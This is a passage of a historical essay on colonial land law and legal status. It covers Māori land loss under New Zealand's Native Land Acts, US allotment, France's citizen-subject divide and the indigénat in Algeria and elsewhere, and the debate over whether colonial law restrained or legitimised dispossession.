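Suppose that 120 people have rights in a block of 4,000 acres, and that land there sells for five shillings an acre, so the block is worth £1,000. Surveying it costs a shilling an acre, or £200, and the hearing costs another £50. The owners have no cash, so they give up 1,000 acres to cover the £250. These figures are invented, and real costs varied a great deal.

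Under the 1865 Act, ten of the 120 receive the title. If they sell the other 3,000 acres for £750, each gets £75, and the remaining 110 people have no legal right to the land or the money.

Under the 1873 Act, all 120 become owners, each with a share equivalent to 25 acres. An agent buys out 70 of them over a few years. The court awards his employer 1,750 acres and leaves 1,250 to the 50 who refused to sell. If those 50 then want separate farms, the Act requires them alone to pay for the subdivision. At a shilling an acre, the new survey costs £62 10s, and they lose another 250 acres to pay for it. They now have 1,000 acres, a quarter of the original block, although they were more than two fifths of its owners and never agreed to sell any of it.

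If they leave the land undivided instead, each share passes to the owner's children. If each owner has four heirs, the 50 owners become 200 in one generation and 800 in two. By then the average share in the 1,250 acres is equivalent to about an acre and a half.

Partition could also make land useless by cutting off access, which the 1865 Act did not require judges to preserve for each new piece. Te Ao Māori News (2024) reports that 70 per cent of the remaining Māori land around Taihape, in the central North Island, is landlocked. Most of the landlocked land lost its access between 1886 and 1912.

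### Wi Parata and the Treaty

A hapū that avoided the Land Court could not count on the ordinary courts to protect its land either. In 1847 the Supreme Court held in *R v Symonds* that the Crown could not extinguish native title in peacetime without the owners' free consent. But in 1877 the same court held in *Wi Parata v Bishop of Wellington* that courts could not review the Crown's dealings with native title.

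Ngāti Toa had offered the Church of England land at Porirua, near Wellington, for a school. The Crown granted the land to the bishop in 1850, but nobody built the school. Wiremu Parata, a Māori leader and former member of Parliament, sued to get the land back. Chief Justice James Prendergast, sitting with Justice Richmond, ruled against him. He held that the Treaty of Waitangi was "a simple nullity" as a cession of sovereignty, because Māori had no political body capable of making one. He also held that only the Crown could decide how to deal with native title, and that the courts could not question a Crown grant on the ground that the Māori owners had not consented.

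Parata had also relied on the Native Rights Act of 1865, which required courts to determine Māori title according to ancient custom. Prendergast replied that a statute could not create customary law that did not exist. By then the Native Land Court had been awarding land by Māori custom for twelve years, and Richmond had spent part of 1873 investigating how it did so.

The Privy Council rejected Prendergast's reasoning in *Nireaha Tamaki v Baker* in 1901, saying it was "rather late in the day" to argue that Māori customary title was unknown to the law. New Zealand's judges protested publicly, and in 1909 Parliament barred Māori from asserting customary title against the Crown in court.

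### How much land went, and by what route

Ward gives figures for Māori land in each district at four dates. Added together for the North Island, they show the following:

| Year | Māori land (million acres) | Share of the North Island |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 23.2 | 80% |
| 1890 | 11.6 | 40% |
| 1910 | 7.7 | 27% |
| 1939 | 2.8 | 10% |

The last figure is probably too low, since Māori freehold land still comes to about 3.5 million acres, most of it in the North Island. The Crown had bought almost all of the South Island before the court existed. Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau*, a page on a website for Māori landowners, puts the Māori share of land nationwide at about 8 per cent in 1920.

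Māori lost less land through confiscation than through purchase. After the wars of the 1860s the government confiscated more than three million acres, mostly in Waikato, Taranaki and the Bay of Plenty, and later returned or paid for about half. In Waikato the Māori share of land fell from 91 per cent in 1860 to 17 per cent in 1890. But it also fell around Gisborne and the East Coast, from 100 per cent to 54 per cent, although the government confiscated much less there.

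Most of the other North Island land that Māori lost after 1865 had passed through the court. Private buyers took much of it, but Te Ara describes the Crown as the dominant acquirer even after the Native Lands Acts. An official return of 1911, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, covers the later years. It shows that the Crown bought nearly 3.2 million acres in the North Island for about £1 million, while private buyers acquired about 500,000 acres. The law banned private sales for most of that period.

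The government had therefore brought back pre-emption and kept the individual titles that were supposed to replace it. It used both in the King Country, or Te Rohe Pōtae, where Māori had kept out surveyors and the court for nearly twenty years after the wars. In 1884 Parliament banned private purchases there. The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission set up in 1975 to inquire into Māori claims against the Crown, describes what followed in *Tribunal finds serious Treaty breaches in report on Te Rohe Pōtae claims*. Local leaders let the court in from 1886 on assurances that they would get secure titles, and after promises of greater self-government. From 1890 the Crown bought individual shares from owners who could sell to no one else and whose hapū could not stop them from selling. By 1905 it had acquired more than 640,000 acres, a third of the district.

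The Waitangi Tribunal found that the court's titles in the district were flawed and made land easier to lose and harder to develop. Earlier in the inquiry, it had found that the court individualised titles "against the express wishes" of the district's Māori. In the far north, the NZ Herald reports, the Tribunal similarly found that the Crown had eroded the political and economic organisation of hapū by imposing the court.

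### Did Māori owners want individual title?

The court's defenders said that Māori had asked for it. Frederick Maning, one of its judges, wrote in 1867 that the 1865 Act met a "vital necessity of the Maori people" by letting them escape communal tenure. Chief Judge Francis Fenton reported that nothing else had done so much to make Māori want peace and trust the legislature. Fenton had some evidence of demand, since the court ordered titles for 1,220,477 acres in its first twenty months under the Act, according to figures at the National Library of New Zealand.

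Both men were defending their own court, and their figures are weaker evidence than they look. One person could bring a whole block before the judges, so the number of applications does not show how many owners wanted a title. A family that feared a rival's claim also had good reason to apply first. Māori usually could not choose a collective title instead, although Parliament knew how to provide one. Under the 1862 Act, a tribe could have obtained a certificate in its own name and asked the governor to approve rules for managing the land.

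There is better evidence that many Māori wanted to choose their own buyers and tenants. In 1897 Māori in the King Country petitioned Parliament for the right to sell or lease to anyone they chose. James Carroll, a Māori politician who served on the 1891 commission, agreed with its criticism of the land laws but dissented from a colleague's proposal to bring back pre-emption. The Daily Telegraph, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that he thought the proposal unwise and possibly illegal. These demands do not amount to support for individual title, because a hapū could have leased land on the open market without first dividing the ownership among its members.

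Some owners did gain. Chiefs named on early certificates collected rents, and others spent the proceeds of sales on houses, stock and tools. A 1908 parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand records a district where Māori farmers had doubled their sheep and cattle in ten years, mostly with capital from one settler family. But some of the most successful Māori farming of the period, among Ngāti Porou on the East Coast, depended on regaining the collective control that the court had taken away. From 1894 the owners of a block could incorporate and elect a committee to run it as a single farm, so they could again borrow money, manage the stock and refuse to sell as a group.

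### Allotment in the United States

A defender of private property could reply that New Zealand never really tried it, because the court gave most owners an undivided share in land listed under many names, when they needed farms of their own. France had similar trouble with undivided shares in Algeria, where it was breaking up shared tenure in the same years. The United States did give people farms under the General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, which let the president divide a reservation into separate holdings of 160 acres for the head of a family and 80 for a single adult.

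The government held each allotment in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or mortgage it and the state could not tax it. The owner then received full title. Many of the Act's supporters believed that a private farm would protect Native families better than treaties had done. Others doubted this from the beginning. In 1880 a minority of a House committee had warned that the real aim of an earlier allotment bill was to get at Indian land and open it to settlers.

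Native nations held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. About 60 million acres were lost because the government treated the land left over after allotment as surplus and opened it to settlers, a power New Zealand's court did not have. Individual owners lost most of the rest, about 27 million acres, through sales, debts and unpaid taxes. The ban on selling allotments often ended early, because from 1906 the secretary of the interior could give full title to anyone he judged competent, and officials sometimes did so without being asked. The Cherokee, whom the 1887 Act had exempted, lost their common land in Oklahoma under a separate law of 1898.

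A separate farm was no safer than an undivided share once its owner could sell it or lose it to debt. Land that stayed in trust was safer, but it passed to heirs in ever smaller shares, as Māori land did. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract in South Dakota that had 439 owners. A third of them received less than five cents a year in rent, and the smallest share earned one cent every 177 years.

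## How did French colonies keep one law for citizens and another for subjects?

In Algeria, France gave most of the population a separate legal status, which governed their family life, their political rights and the offences they could be charged with. In New Zealand, by contrast, Māori came under much the same criminal law as the settlers and elected four members of Parliament from 1867, although Parliament wrote special land laws for them.

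France invaded Algeria in 1830 and annexed it in 1834. When Algiers surrendered in 1830, the French commander promised to respect the inhabitants' freedom, religion and property. The French broke this promise the same year by forcing people to sell their houses in the city (Weil 2003, *Le statut des musulmans en Algérie coloniale*).

In France, the Civil Code gave civil rights to anyone who was French. Judges in Algeria separated nationality from those rights. From 1836, according to Renucci's *Le débat sur le statut politique des israélites en Algérie*, they treated the conquered population as French nationals but not as citizens. A court later reasoned that Algerians had to be French because they lived under French sovereignty and could not claim any other nationality. This status kept other states from claiming them but gave them few rights against France.

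### Citizenship on application

Napoleon III wrote the distinction into law with the sénatus-consulte (an act of the imperial Senate) of 14 July 1865. It declared Algerian Muslims and Jews French, but left them under their own religious law in matters such as marriage and inheritance. Lawyers called this their "personal status". Surkis (2010), in *Propriété, polygamie et statut personnel en Algérie coloniale, 1830-1873*, describes the act as the foundation of a discriminatory legal system in Algeria and the rest of the empire.

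Muslims and Jews could apply for the rights of a French citizen if they agreed to live under the Civil Code. A Muslim could keep his faith but had to give up five customs, including polygamy and a husband's right to end his marriage at will.

On 24 October 1870, weeks after Napoleon III fell, the provisional government made nearly all Algerian Jews citizens without requiring them to apply, by a decree named after the justice minister, Adolphe Crémieux. Many had wanted this, and 10,000 had signed a petition for it in 1865. Weil says the government was also trying to steady an unstable colony, where the decree added about 35,000 citizens to a French population of about 90,000. In 1889 Parliament also gave citizenship to the Algerian-born children of Spanish, Italian and other foreign settlers, but excluded Muslims at the request of Algeria's deputies.

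Muslims therefore still had to apply under the 1865 act. In the fifty years to 1915, France naturalised 2,396 of them, fewer than fifty a year from a population of more than three million. The usual explanation is that Muslims did not want to give up their personal status, which is probably true of most, but Weil shows that officials also turned away willing applicants. An applicant needed eight documents, an inquiry into his morals and family, and a decree signed by the head of state. In September 1871, groups of Kabyles, from the mountains east of Algiers, came to the port of Bougie to apply. The army jailed the most influential and sent horsemen to keep others at home, though 82 registered. Later, a court in Kabylia left 72 applications untouched for two to four years.

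Even conversion to Christianity did not change a Muslim's legal status. In 1903 the Algiers appeal court ruled that "Muslim" was not a purely religious term but covered everyone of Muslim origin whom France had not admitted to citizenship. A Catholic convert therefore remained legally a Muslim until the government naturalised him.

France did not always require voters to live under the Civil Code. In four towns in Senegal and in its small Indian territories, it let inhabitants vote while keeping their personal status. In Algeria, Muslims far outnumbered the settlers and would have outvoted them on the same terms.

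### Land under two laws

Until 1863 French officials in Algeria confined tribes to part of their land and took the rest, on the theory that the state owned the land and the tribes only used it. Napoleon III stopped this with another sénatus-consulte, on 22 April 1863, which declared the tribes owners of the land they had traditionally and permanently used. Officials were to mark out each tribe's territory, divide it among local communities called douars, and eventually create individual titles. By 1870 they had surveyed about 6.9 million hectares under this act and classed about a seventh of that land, roughly a million hectares, as state property, much of it forest.

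Mohammed el-Mokrani, a nobleman who had served the French, began a revolt in March 1871, after Prussia had defeated France. The revolt spread across much of eastern Algeria. After the army put it down, the government fined the rebel tribes about 36 million francs and sequestrated their land, including that of people who had not fought. The government let the tribes buy back much of the land but kept about 450,000 hectares for colonisation. Parliament promised 100,000 hectares to French people leaving Alsace and Lorraine, which Germany had just annexed.

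The law of 26 July 1873, named after the Algiers deputy Auguste Warnier, transferred land through the market. It placed Algerian land under French property law, whoever owned it, and provided for individual titles. Under the Civil Code, any co-owner could demand a division. If the land could not sensibly be divided, a court could auction all of it. Muslim law had let co-owners buy back a share that one of them sold to a stranger, but the 1873 law restricted this right. A speculator could therefore buy one relative's share and force the whole family to sell. In a notorious case near Mostaganem in 1885, a lawyer's clerk bought nearly 300 hectares from about 500 co-owners for 20 francs, after legal costs of about 11,000 francs.

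Europeans owned roughly 765,000 hectares in Algeria in 1870 and more than 1.6 million in 1890, counting both state grants and private purchases. France had let Muslims keep their own rules on marriage and then used those rules to deny them citizenship, but it overrode their rules on land, which had made it harder for outsiders to buy them out.

### Offences that only subjects could commit

Algerian Muslims were already subject to French criminal law for crimes such as theft and murder. The indigénat, often called the "native code", added offences that did not exist for citizens. Merle (2004), in *De la « légalisation » de la violence en contexte colonial*, traces it to the conquest, when the army could detain Algerians, fine them or seize their property without a hearing. A law of 28 June 1881 gave civilian administrators the power to punish in the "mixed communes", large rural districts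 with few Europeans.

The following year the government listed 41 offences. An Algerian could be punished for leaving his commune without a travel permit, attending an unauthorised meeting, speaking offensively to an off-duty official, or repeating a complaint to an authority that had already ruled on it. The administrator decided guilt without a trial and could impose up to five days in jail and a fine of 15 francs. In communes with larger European populations, a justice of the peace heard these cases.

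The governor-general had much wider powers. He could intern people, seize their land and fine whole communities, for example after a forest fire. France thus kept in peacetime the collective penalties it had used against the rebels of 1871. For decades the law did not list the acts he could punish or set a maximum term of internment. In 1914 Parliament limited internment to two years' compulsory residence in one place.

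Around 1900, the government also created separate criminal courts for Algerians, the "native repressive tribunals". Ghabrial's *Emergency by Design* links them to settlers' fears of banditry and mass uprisings.

France had authorised a similar system in Cochinchina, now southern Vietnam, a month before the Algerian law. It introduced the indigénat in Senegal and New Caledonia in 1887, extended it to all of French West Africa in 1904, and eventually applied it in most of the empire. Each colony had its own list of offences. In New Caledonia, the indigenous Kanak could not leave their district without permission, enter a bar, or walk in the streets of the capital after eight in the evening. Local officials could jail them for 15 days and fine them 100 francs. In 1907, a colonial inspector named Revel found that the ordinary penal code already covered seven of the colony's eleven special offences,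 so for those seven the indigénat mainly allowed officials to punish Kanak without a judge.

In West Africa, a decree of 1924 capped penalties at 5 or 15 days in jail and fines of 15 or 100 francs, depending on the district. Governors could also confine people to a place, or ban them from one, for up to ten years. The decree cut the list of offences from about fifty to twelve, but one of the twelve was any act likely to weaken respect for French authority (Mann 2009, *What Was the Indigénat?*), so the shorter list could cover just as much.

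More than half of the punishments recorded in French West Africa in the mid-1930s concerned taxes or compulsory labour. In San, a district of what is now Mali, only about a fifth of the punishments between 1941 and 1944 concerned taxes, and nearly as many were for disobeying officials. The local commandant kept 31 men from one village bound for six days because they had interfered with military recruitment. In 1932 a man there had died after a week in detention for a "bad attitude" towards paying his taxes, and Mann thinks a beating almost certainly killed him. Such local records are often the best evidence available, because commandants resisted keeping registers of punishments. Merle could not find the registers for New Caledonia.

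### Temporary for sixty years

Since the Revolution, France had promised equality before the law and kept judges separate from administrators. The indigénat violated both principles. Its defenders seldom denied this, but they said it was temporary. Parliament passed the 1881 law for a seven-year term, as a stage between military rule and ordinary justice, and then kept renewing it.

Supporters also made a practical case. One deputy told the Chamber in 1888 that a mixed commune could be as large as a French department, and that justices of the peace arrived from France without a word of Arabic and had to trust whatever interpreter they could find. He argued that an administrator who knew the language and answered to his superiors would protect Algerians better than such a judge. The argument had some force given the courts Algeria had. But the government could have trained or hired judges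 who spoke Arabic. The deputy also objected that this would cost too much.

Most defenders of separate laws also thought Algerians and Africans were not ready for French law. *The Exception and the Rule on French Colonial Law* finds that the overwhelming majority of ministers, legislators and lawyers involved in colonial policy believed the "inferiority" of colonised peoples required special rules. Louis Rinn, a colonial official quoted in the French journal *Contretemps*, called it imprudent and mistaken to apply ordinary law to Algerians.

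The critics in Paris objected to letting one official both judge and punish, though most accepted French rule and many accepted emergency powers against revolt. In June 1888 Senator Le Breton called the system a "legal monstrosity". Alexandre Isaac, a senator from Guadeloupe, asked what it meant to call Algerians French if this gave them no legal protection. Parliament responded by halving the list of offences, requiring administrators to record punishments and allowing appeals to their superiors. Isaac pointed out that an Algerian who could not write would have to appeal in person, but needed a permit to leave his commune.

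The argument from personal status was even weaker. A difference in marriage law might justify separate family courts, but it had nothing to do with whether a man needed a permit to travel or could be jailed without trial. The Christian converts who remained under the indigénat show that being subject to it did not depend on religious belief.

The indigénat was supposed to be temporary, but few people were exempted from it as individuals. From 1934 to 1938 France exempted 400 to 500 individuals a year, with their families, in a West African population of about 15 million. It had exempted army veterans as a group in 1918, but local commandants often ignored this. When the government consulted commandants in the Soudan in 1937, only one, F. H. Troupeau of San, called for abolishing the indigénat. He wrote that nobody, whatever the colour of his skin, should be jailed except by a court independent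 of the administration, and that he had governed without ever using the indigénat.

### Why citizens kept their rights

The special law applied to people rather than places. An Algerian farmer who left his village without a permit committed an offence, but his French neighbour did not. Officials could therefore use powers against subjects that would have been intolerable in France. Because these powers did not threaten any citizen, voters in France had little personal reason to oppose them.

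Subjects also had too few votes to change the law. From 1884 Muslims could hold no more than a quarter of the seats on a municipal council, and their councillors could not help choose the mayor. In the assembly that voted Algeria's budget from 1898, 630,000 Europeans had 48 delegates and 3.6 million Muslims had 21. Algeria's settlers also elected deputies to Paris, who helped defeat proposals for wider Muslim citizenship in the 1880s and 1890s. In 1936 Léon Blum's government proposed letting about 24,000 Muslims vote alongside citizens without giving up their personal status. The settlers' representatives strongly opposed the bill, and Parliament never passed it.

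Citizenship was less secure for some people than for others. The Vichy government repealed the Crémieux decree in October 1940 and made Algeria's Jews subjects again, seventy years after they had become citizens. The French authorities in Algiers restored their citizenship only in October 1943, almost a year after Allied troops landed there.

In Algeria, justices of the peace took over the administrators' power to punish in 1927, and an ordinance of 7 March 1944 put Muslims under the same criminal law and courts as other French people. The government abolished the indigénat in the other colonies by decrees in 1945 and 1946, after pressure from African politicians. In May 1946 a law named after one of these politicians, the Senegalese deputy Lamine Guèye, made all French nationals citizens.

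The new citizens of Algeria still did not have equal votes. The 1944 ordinance admitted about 60,000 Muslims to the settlers' electorate and put the other Muslim men, about 1.2 million, in a separate one. From 1945 each electorate chose 15 deputies, although Muslims were the great majority of the population. France kept the two electorates until 1958, four years into Algeria's war of independence.

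## Did colonial law restrain dispossession or only legitimise it?

French politicians who attacked the indigénat in 1888 got its list of offences halved, but the code lasted for more than fifty years afterwards. Historians of colonial law disagree about how to interpret such a record. Some think that claiming to act lawfully forced governments to accept limits on what they could take, while others think it mainly made the taking easier.

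### The argument for restraint

The best-known argument that law restrains rulers comes from the historian E. P. Thompson's *Whigs and Hunters* (1975), a study of the Black Act of 1723, under which English courts could hang people for poaching deer in disguise. Thompson, a Marxist, knew that the act protected the property of the men who passed it. But he argued that law cannot justify a ruling class if everyone can see that it always favours that class. Judges therefore have to follow their own rules and sometimes find for the weaker side, and rulers who rely on law to justify their power cannot ignore it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Thompson thought this applied even in the British Empire, though less strongly. Even if the talk of legality there was a mask, he wrote, it was one "which Gandhi and Nehru were to borrow" in opposing British rule.

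In *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), the legal historian Stuart Banner explains why governments in North America kept buying land that they could often have seized. Early colonists were too weak to seize much, and buying usually cost less than a war. By the time colonists were strong enough to take more, officials had treated Native people as owners for generations, and many settlers' titles derived from earlier purchases. Banner places most of the sales between conquest and contract, and thinks the colonists' greatest advantage was often their control of the rules and courts that governed the sales.

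Other historians have looked at what indigenous litigants did. Lauren Benton shows in *Law and Colonial Cultures* (2002) that empires usually had several overlapping jurisdictions, and that people under colonial rule learned to play one off against another. *Native Claims* (2012), a collection of essays edited by Saliha Belmessous, follows indigenous peoples' legal arguments against European claims from the sixteenth century to the twentieth. The people who made these arguments evidently thought colonial law might help them, although many had no other peaceful way to resist.

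### The argument for legitimation

Robert A. Williams, a legal scholar and member of the Lumbee Tribe, calls law the West's "most vital and effective instrument of empire" in *The American Indian in Western Legal Thought* (1990). He argues that from the Crusades onwards, European lawyers treated their own norms as universal and other peoples' departures from them as grounds for conquest. In his view, *Johnson v. M'Intosh* brought this reasoning into American law, where later judges could follow it as ordinary precedent.

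Anghie finds the same pattern in Vitoria, in the nineteenth century and in the League of Nations. Lawyers described a gap between civilised and uncivilised peoples, then designed rules to close it, and those rules gave outsiders more control. On this account, a people could lose out even when it won cases, because it had to argue in terms that already ranked it below its opponent.

In 2010 the Onondaga lawyer Tonya Gonnella Frichner presented a preliminary study of the doctrine of discovery to the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues. A UN press release on the session describes discovery doctrines as the historical root of continuing violations of indigenous rights, and as a "legal" rationale for stealing land and putting Native children in boarding schools. This treats the doctrine as a cause of these abuses, which is a much stronger claim than saying that lawyers used it to excuse them.

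Thompson accepted that law legitimises power, and nobody on the other side denies that indigenous peoples sometimes won. The two sides disagree about whether those victories affected who ended up with the land. A good test is whether law ever made a government give up something it wanted and was strong enough to take.

### Four cases where law made a difference

Britain issued the Royal Proclamation on 7 October 1763, after taking over France's claims to Canada and the land east of the Mississippi. That summer an alliance of Native nations had captured several British forts around the Great Lakes, and the government wanted to avoid another expensive war. It forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, banned private purchases of Native land, and required the Crown to buy any such land at a public meeting of the nation concerned. Reid (2010), in *The Doctrine of Discovery and Canadian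 Law*, quotes the Proclamation's promise that Indians "should not be molested or disturbed" on land they had not ceded or sold. She points out that the same sentence calls this land part of "Our Dominions", though no Native nation had given up sovereignty over it. The Proclamation also let officers enter Native territory to arrest fugitives without asking permission.

The legal historian John Borrows reads the Royal Proclamation of 1763 more favourably. In 1764 a British official presented it to about 2,000 Native people at Niagara, where the two sides exchanged gifts and wampum belts. Borrows argues that the Proclamation then became part of a treaty, and that the British text alone cannot show everything the two sides agreed.

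The Royal Proclamation of 1763 restrained speculators, and the men who bought land from the Illinois and Piankashaw never got it. It restrained settlers much less. George Washington, who wanted western land, privately called it "a temporary expedient to quiet the Minds of the Indians", and in 1768 the Crown moved the boundary west by buying Shawnee hunting grounds from the Haudenosaunee. In Canada, officials later followed the Proclamation's procedure across most of Ontario, so they at least had to ask Indigenous nations for the land. They made almost no treaties on the mainland of British Columbia.

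*R v Symonds* (1847) also protected Māori owners mainly from private buyers. C. Hunter McIntosh had bought land from Māori after a governor waived the Crown's exclusive right to purchase it, but the Crown then granted the same land to someone else. Justice Chapman, in the judgment printed as *Supreme Court Judgment Text*, considered whether McIntosh's purchase, which everyone accepted was fair, could defeat that grant. The court held that it could not. The end of the judgment, printed in the New Zealand Government Gazette's *Judgment Continuation, Council Notice, Caution*, states that without valid authority from the Crown, McIntosh was "simply a purchaser from the natives".

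Chapman's statement that native title could not be extinguished in peacetime without the owners' free consent therefore did not decide the case, and no Māori owner was a party to it. In the passage reprinted in NFSA's *R v Symonds*, he immediately adds that the courts must also uphold the Queen's exclusive right to extinguish that title. The following year the Crown used its monopoly to buy more than 13 million acres from Ngāi Tahu for £2,000.

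Chapman drew on American law, including *Johnson*. Watson finds in *The Impact of the American Doctrine of Discovery on Native Land Rights* (2011) that lawyers in Australia, New Zealand and Canada used *Johnson* both to limit indigenous land rights and to show that such rights existed. Similarly, Chapman's words helped to confirm the Crown's monopoly, but more than fifty years later, in 1901, the Privy Council quoted them in favour of a Māori litigant.

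The defeat of the Gold Coast Lands Bill is better evidence for restraint, because the government itself gave way. In 1894 officials in what is now Ghana proposed to vest "waste" land, forests and minerals in the Crown, but dropped the plan after protests. The governor, William Maxwell, tried again in 1897 with a bill that would have let the government administer land it classed as public. The bill would also have given Africans a "settler's right" to the land they occupied, which opponents said would make them settlers in their own country.

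Chiefs and lawyers on the coast formed the Aborigines' Rights Protection Society to fight the bill. John Mensah Sarbah, a London-trained barrister, argued against it before the colony's legislative council. The same year he published a book on Fante customary law, which made it harder to claim that the land had no owners. In August 1898 three delegates met the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, in London, and he agreed to withdraw the bill. No court had ordered him to, and although the delegates' argument about title was strong, he had other reasons to accept it. British merchants also disliked the bill, since they preferred to negotiate with chiefs, and a revolt over a new tax in Sierra Leone that year had shown the danger of unpopular legislation.

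In Lagos, a landowner won in court after the colonial government took land at Apapa, on the mainland opposite the island, under an ordinance allowing compulsory acquisition for public purposes. Amodu Tijani, a chief who held the title of Oluwa, claimed the land's full value for his community. The colony's chief justice awarded him only the value of a "seigneurial right" to manage the land and collect small rents, and left unclear whether anyone would be paid for the land itself.

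Lord Haldane reversed this decision in the Privy Council's *Amodu Tijani v The Secretary, Southern Provinces* (1921). He warned that judges sometimes forced other peoples' land rights into English categories without noticing. A community's right to use its land could be so complete that the Crown's radical title amounted only to "comparatively limited rights of administrative interference". The king of Lagos had ceded his territory to Britain in 1861, but Haldane held that a change of sovereign is presumed to leave private owners' rights intact. He also cited an 1862 Commons debate in which the government said that the white-cap chiefs, including the Oluwa, were the real possessors of the land.

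Amodu Tijani won compensation, but the government kept Apapa. The government also owed nothing for land it classed as unoccupied, unless someone had put that land to certain uses for at least six months in the previous ten years, so it could take fallow land without paying. A native council would divide the money, subject to the governor's approval.

In the Southern Rhodesia case three years earlier, Lord Sumner had started from the same presumption in favour of existing owners, but found that white settlement displaced it. Nobody was planning to settle Europeans in Lagos, and Haldane found nothing to displace the presumption there.

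### Rights that failed

Some African rulers relied on the old English right not to be imprisoned without trial. In June 1895 the governor of the Cape Colony had Sigcau, paramount chief of the Mpondo, detained by proclamation for obstructing officials. The Cape's chief justice, Henry de Villiers, freed him. He reasoned that if a governor could exile a man by decree he could also have him executed, and that Englishmen living in the territory could be treated the same way. The Cape government appealed to the Privy Council and lost in 1897. Lord Watson, who eight years earlier had described New South Wales as practically unoccupied, gave the judgment.

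*Detention Comes to Court*, a chapter of the legal history *Imperial Incarceration*, reports that the Cape afterwards paid Sigcau £1,000 for false imprisonment. Its parliament then let the governor detain anyone in the region he thought dangerous for up to three months, and validated every earlier proclamation except the one against Sigcau. The government's law officers in London saw no legal objection. Sigcau kept his victory, but other Africans in the region could no longer rely on it.

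Sekgoma Letsholathibe, chief of the Tawana in the north-west of the Bechuanaland Protectorate, was less fortunate than Sigcau. In 1895 British officials had promised to guarantee him possession of his country. In 1906 they detained him during a dispute over the chieftainship, gave his position to his nephew, and discovered that they had no legal basis for holding him. That December the high commissioner issued a proclamation that authorised detaining Sekgoma by name. The commissioner had already planned to send him abroad by a route that avoided the Cape, whose court had freed Sigcau. Ministers in London vetoed deportation, partly because Sekgoma had committed no offence, so he stayed under guard in a house at Gaberones.

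Officials took more care over Sekgoma's cattle than over his liberty. They decided that they could not appoint someone to manage his property, because such powers were meant for convicts, and they set up a special court to hear his claims. His agent, Charles Riley, recovered 637 cattle in one court and 1,260 of the more than 8,500 he claimed in the other. Sekgoma's claim to many of the rest depended on his right to be chief. The cattle gave him the money to sue in London, and he turned down a farm in the Transvaal, saying that he wanted his case tried in England "or else to be killed". He had some support there, and Hansard records Sir Henry Cotton asking the government in October 1908 about his detention without charge.

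In 1910 the Court of Appeal ruled against Sekgoma in *Ex parte Sekgome*. An Order in Council of 1891, as summarised in *Rex v Earl of Crewe, Ex parte Sekgome*, let the high commissioner do "lawful" things and make proclamations for peace and good government. Sekgoma's lawyers argued that jailing a man without trial was not lawful and did not serve peace and good government. The judges held that Bechuanaland was a foreign country and that Parliament had let the Crown make whatever law it chose there, including a law against one man. Lord Justice Farwell feared that applying the habeas corpus acts where Africans greatly outnumbered Europeans could be a death sentence for the whites. The government eventually let Sekgoma settle with his followers elsewhere in the protectorate.

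The protectorate's status as a foreign country also helped to defeat the Maasai three years later. British subjects had a better chance, but even they could wait years for a ruling. Eshugbayi, the Eleko (traditional ruler) of Lagos, challenged his removal from the town in 1925. He had to go to the Privy Council in 1928 to establish that he could apply to another judge, and again in 1931, when Lord Atkin held in *Eshugbayi Eleko v The Officer Administering the Government of Nigeria No 2* that a court had to examine whether the governor had acted within his powers. The government let him return that year, before any court had done so.

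A government could also keep people out of court altogether. In the 1920s an alliance of First Nations in British Columbia wanted to take its land claim to the Privy Council. In 1927 the Canadian parliament rejected the claim and made it an offence to raise money from Indians for such a claim without an official's permission. The ban lasted until 1951.

### What the land figures show

These cases show what judges and ministers did, but not how much land changed hands. Farrell, Burow and colleagues tried to measure the loss across the contiguous United States in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021). They used treaties, claims records and tribal archives to identify the counties where each people had lived, then compared these with present-day reservations and other recognised tribal areas.

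The area in which any tribe had a recorded presence fell from about 7 million square kilometres to about 427,000, a reduction of 93.9 per cent. If an area used by several tribes is counted once for each of them, the reduction is 98.9 per cent. About 42 per cent of the tribes have no recognised land today, and among those that do, the median tribe has 0.4 per cent of its earlier area. Their present land also gets less rain on average and is less likely to lie over oil and gas, although it is lower-lying and less rugged.

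Farrell and colleagues used a rough method. They counted a whole county if a tribe had held any part of it, which can exaggerate a single tribe's holdings. The historical records leave out some smaller peoples, and the present-day figure includes large areas of Oklahoma where tribes own little of the land, so the overall loss may be greater than estimated. The study measured how much land tribes lost, but not whether they lost it by purchase, statute or force, and it cannot show how much faster they would have lost it without legal protection. But the results do limit what anyone can claim for that protection, since the United States recognised a right of occupancy throughout most of the period and tribes still lost nearly all their land.

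Prices are hard to interpret too. The historian Robert Lee calculated in 2017 that the United States had paid Native nations about $2.6 billion for land in the Louisiana Purchase, including later settlements. It had paid France $15 million. The payments to Native nations were a real cost, which supports Banner's argument, but a low price may reflect the government's monopoly on buying, a threat or a seller's debts.

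The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney offered a simpler explanation for the purchases in *Raid or Trade?* (1994). They assumed that settlers bought land when fighting for it would cost more, and compared the numbers of treaties and battles over time. Battles became more common relative to treaties after the United States acquired a larger standing army, which let settlers pass the cost of fighting to taxpayers elsewhere. Counting treaties does not show whether people signed them freely, but the political scientist Arthur Spirling (2012) analysed the wording of nearly 600 treaties and agreements and found that their terms became harsher during the nineteenth century as American power grew. Congress's decision to end formal treaty-making in 1871 had little effect on the terms.

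### When did a legal right hold?

The evidence suggests that law most clearly restrained how governments took land and what they paid for it, but that where many settlers wanted land, law legitimised dispossession rather than preventing it. Thompson argued that law can legitimise power only if it is sometimes fair. This did restrain colonial governments, but how much depended on whom they needed to persuade. In England, that included people who might be hanged under the Black Act. Colonial governments more often needed to persuade rival powers, settlers or voters in Europe, all of whom they could satisfy without being fair to the inhabitants.

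Where a right held, some or all of five conditions were usually present: an enforcer independent of the people taking the land, access to a court, rival powers or allies at home, few settlers, and owners whose work or cooperation the government needed. Several of these conditions occurred together in West Africa, so a handful of cases cannot show how much each one mattered.

Colonial law seems rarely to have restrained dispossession without an independent enforcer. Haldane could overrule the Lagos judges because he did not answer to the colony's government, and ministers in London stopped Sekgoma's deportation for much the same reason. The judgment in *Worcester* favoured the Cherokee, but the president was unwilling to act on it. Settlers who governed themselves could also change the law after losing in court, as the Cape's did after Sigcau's case. Southern Rhodesia's settlers gained self-government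 in 1923 and in 1930 reserved about half the country for Europeans, who made up roughly one in twenty of its people.

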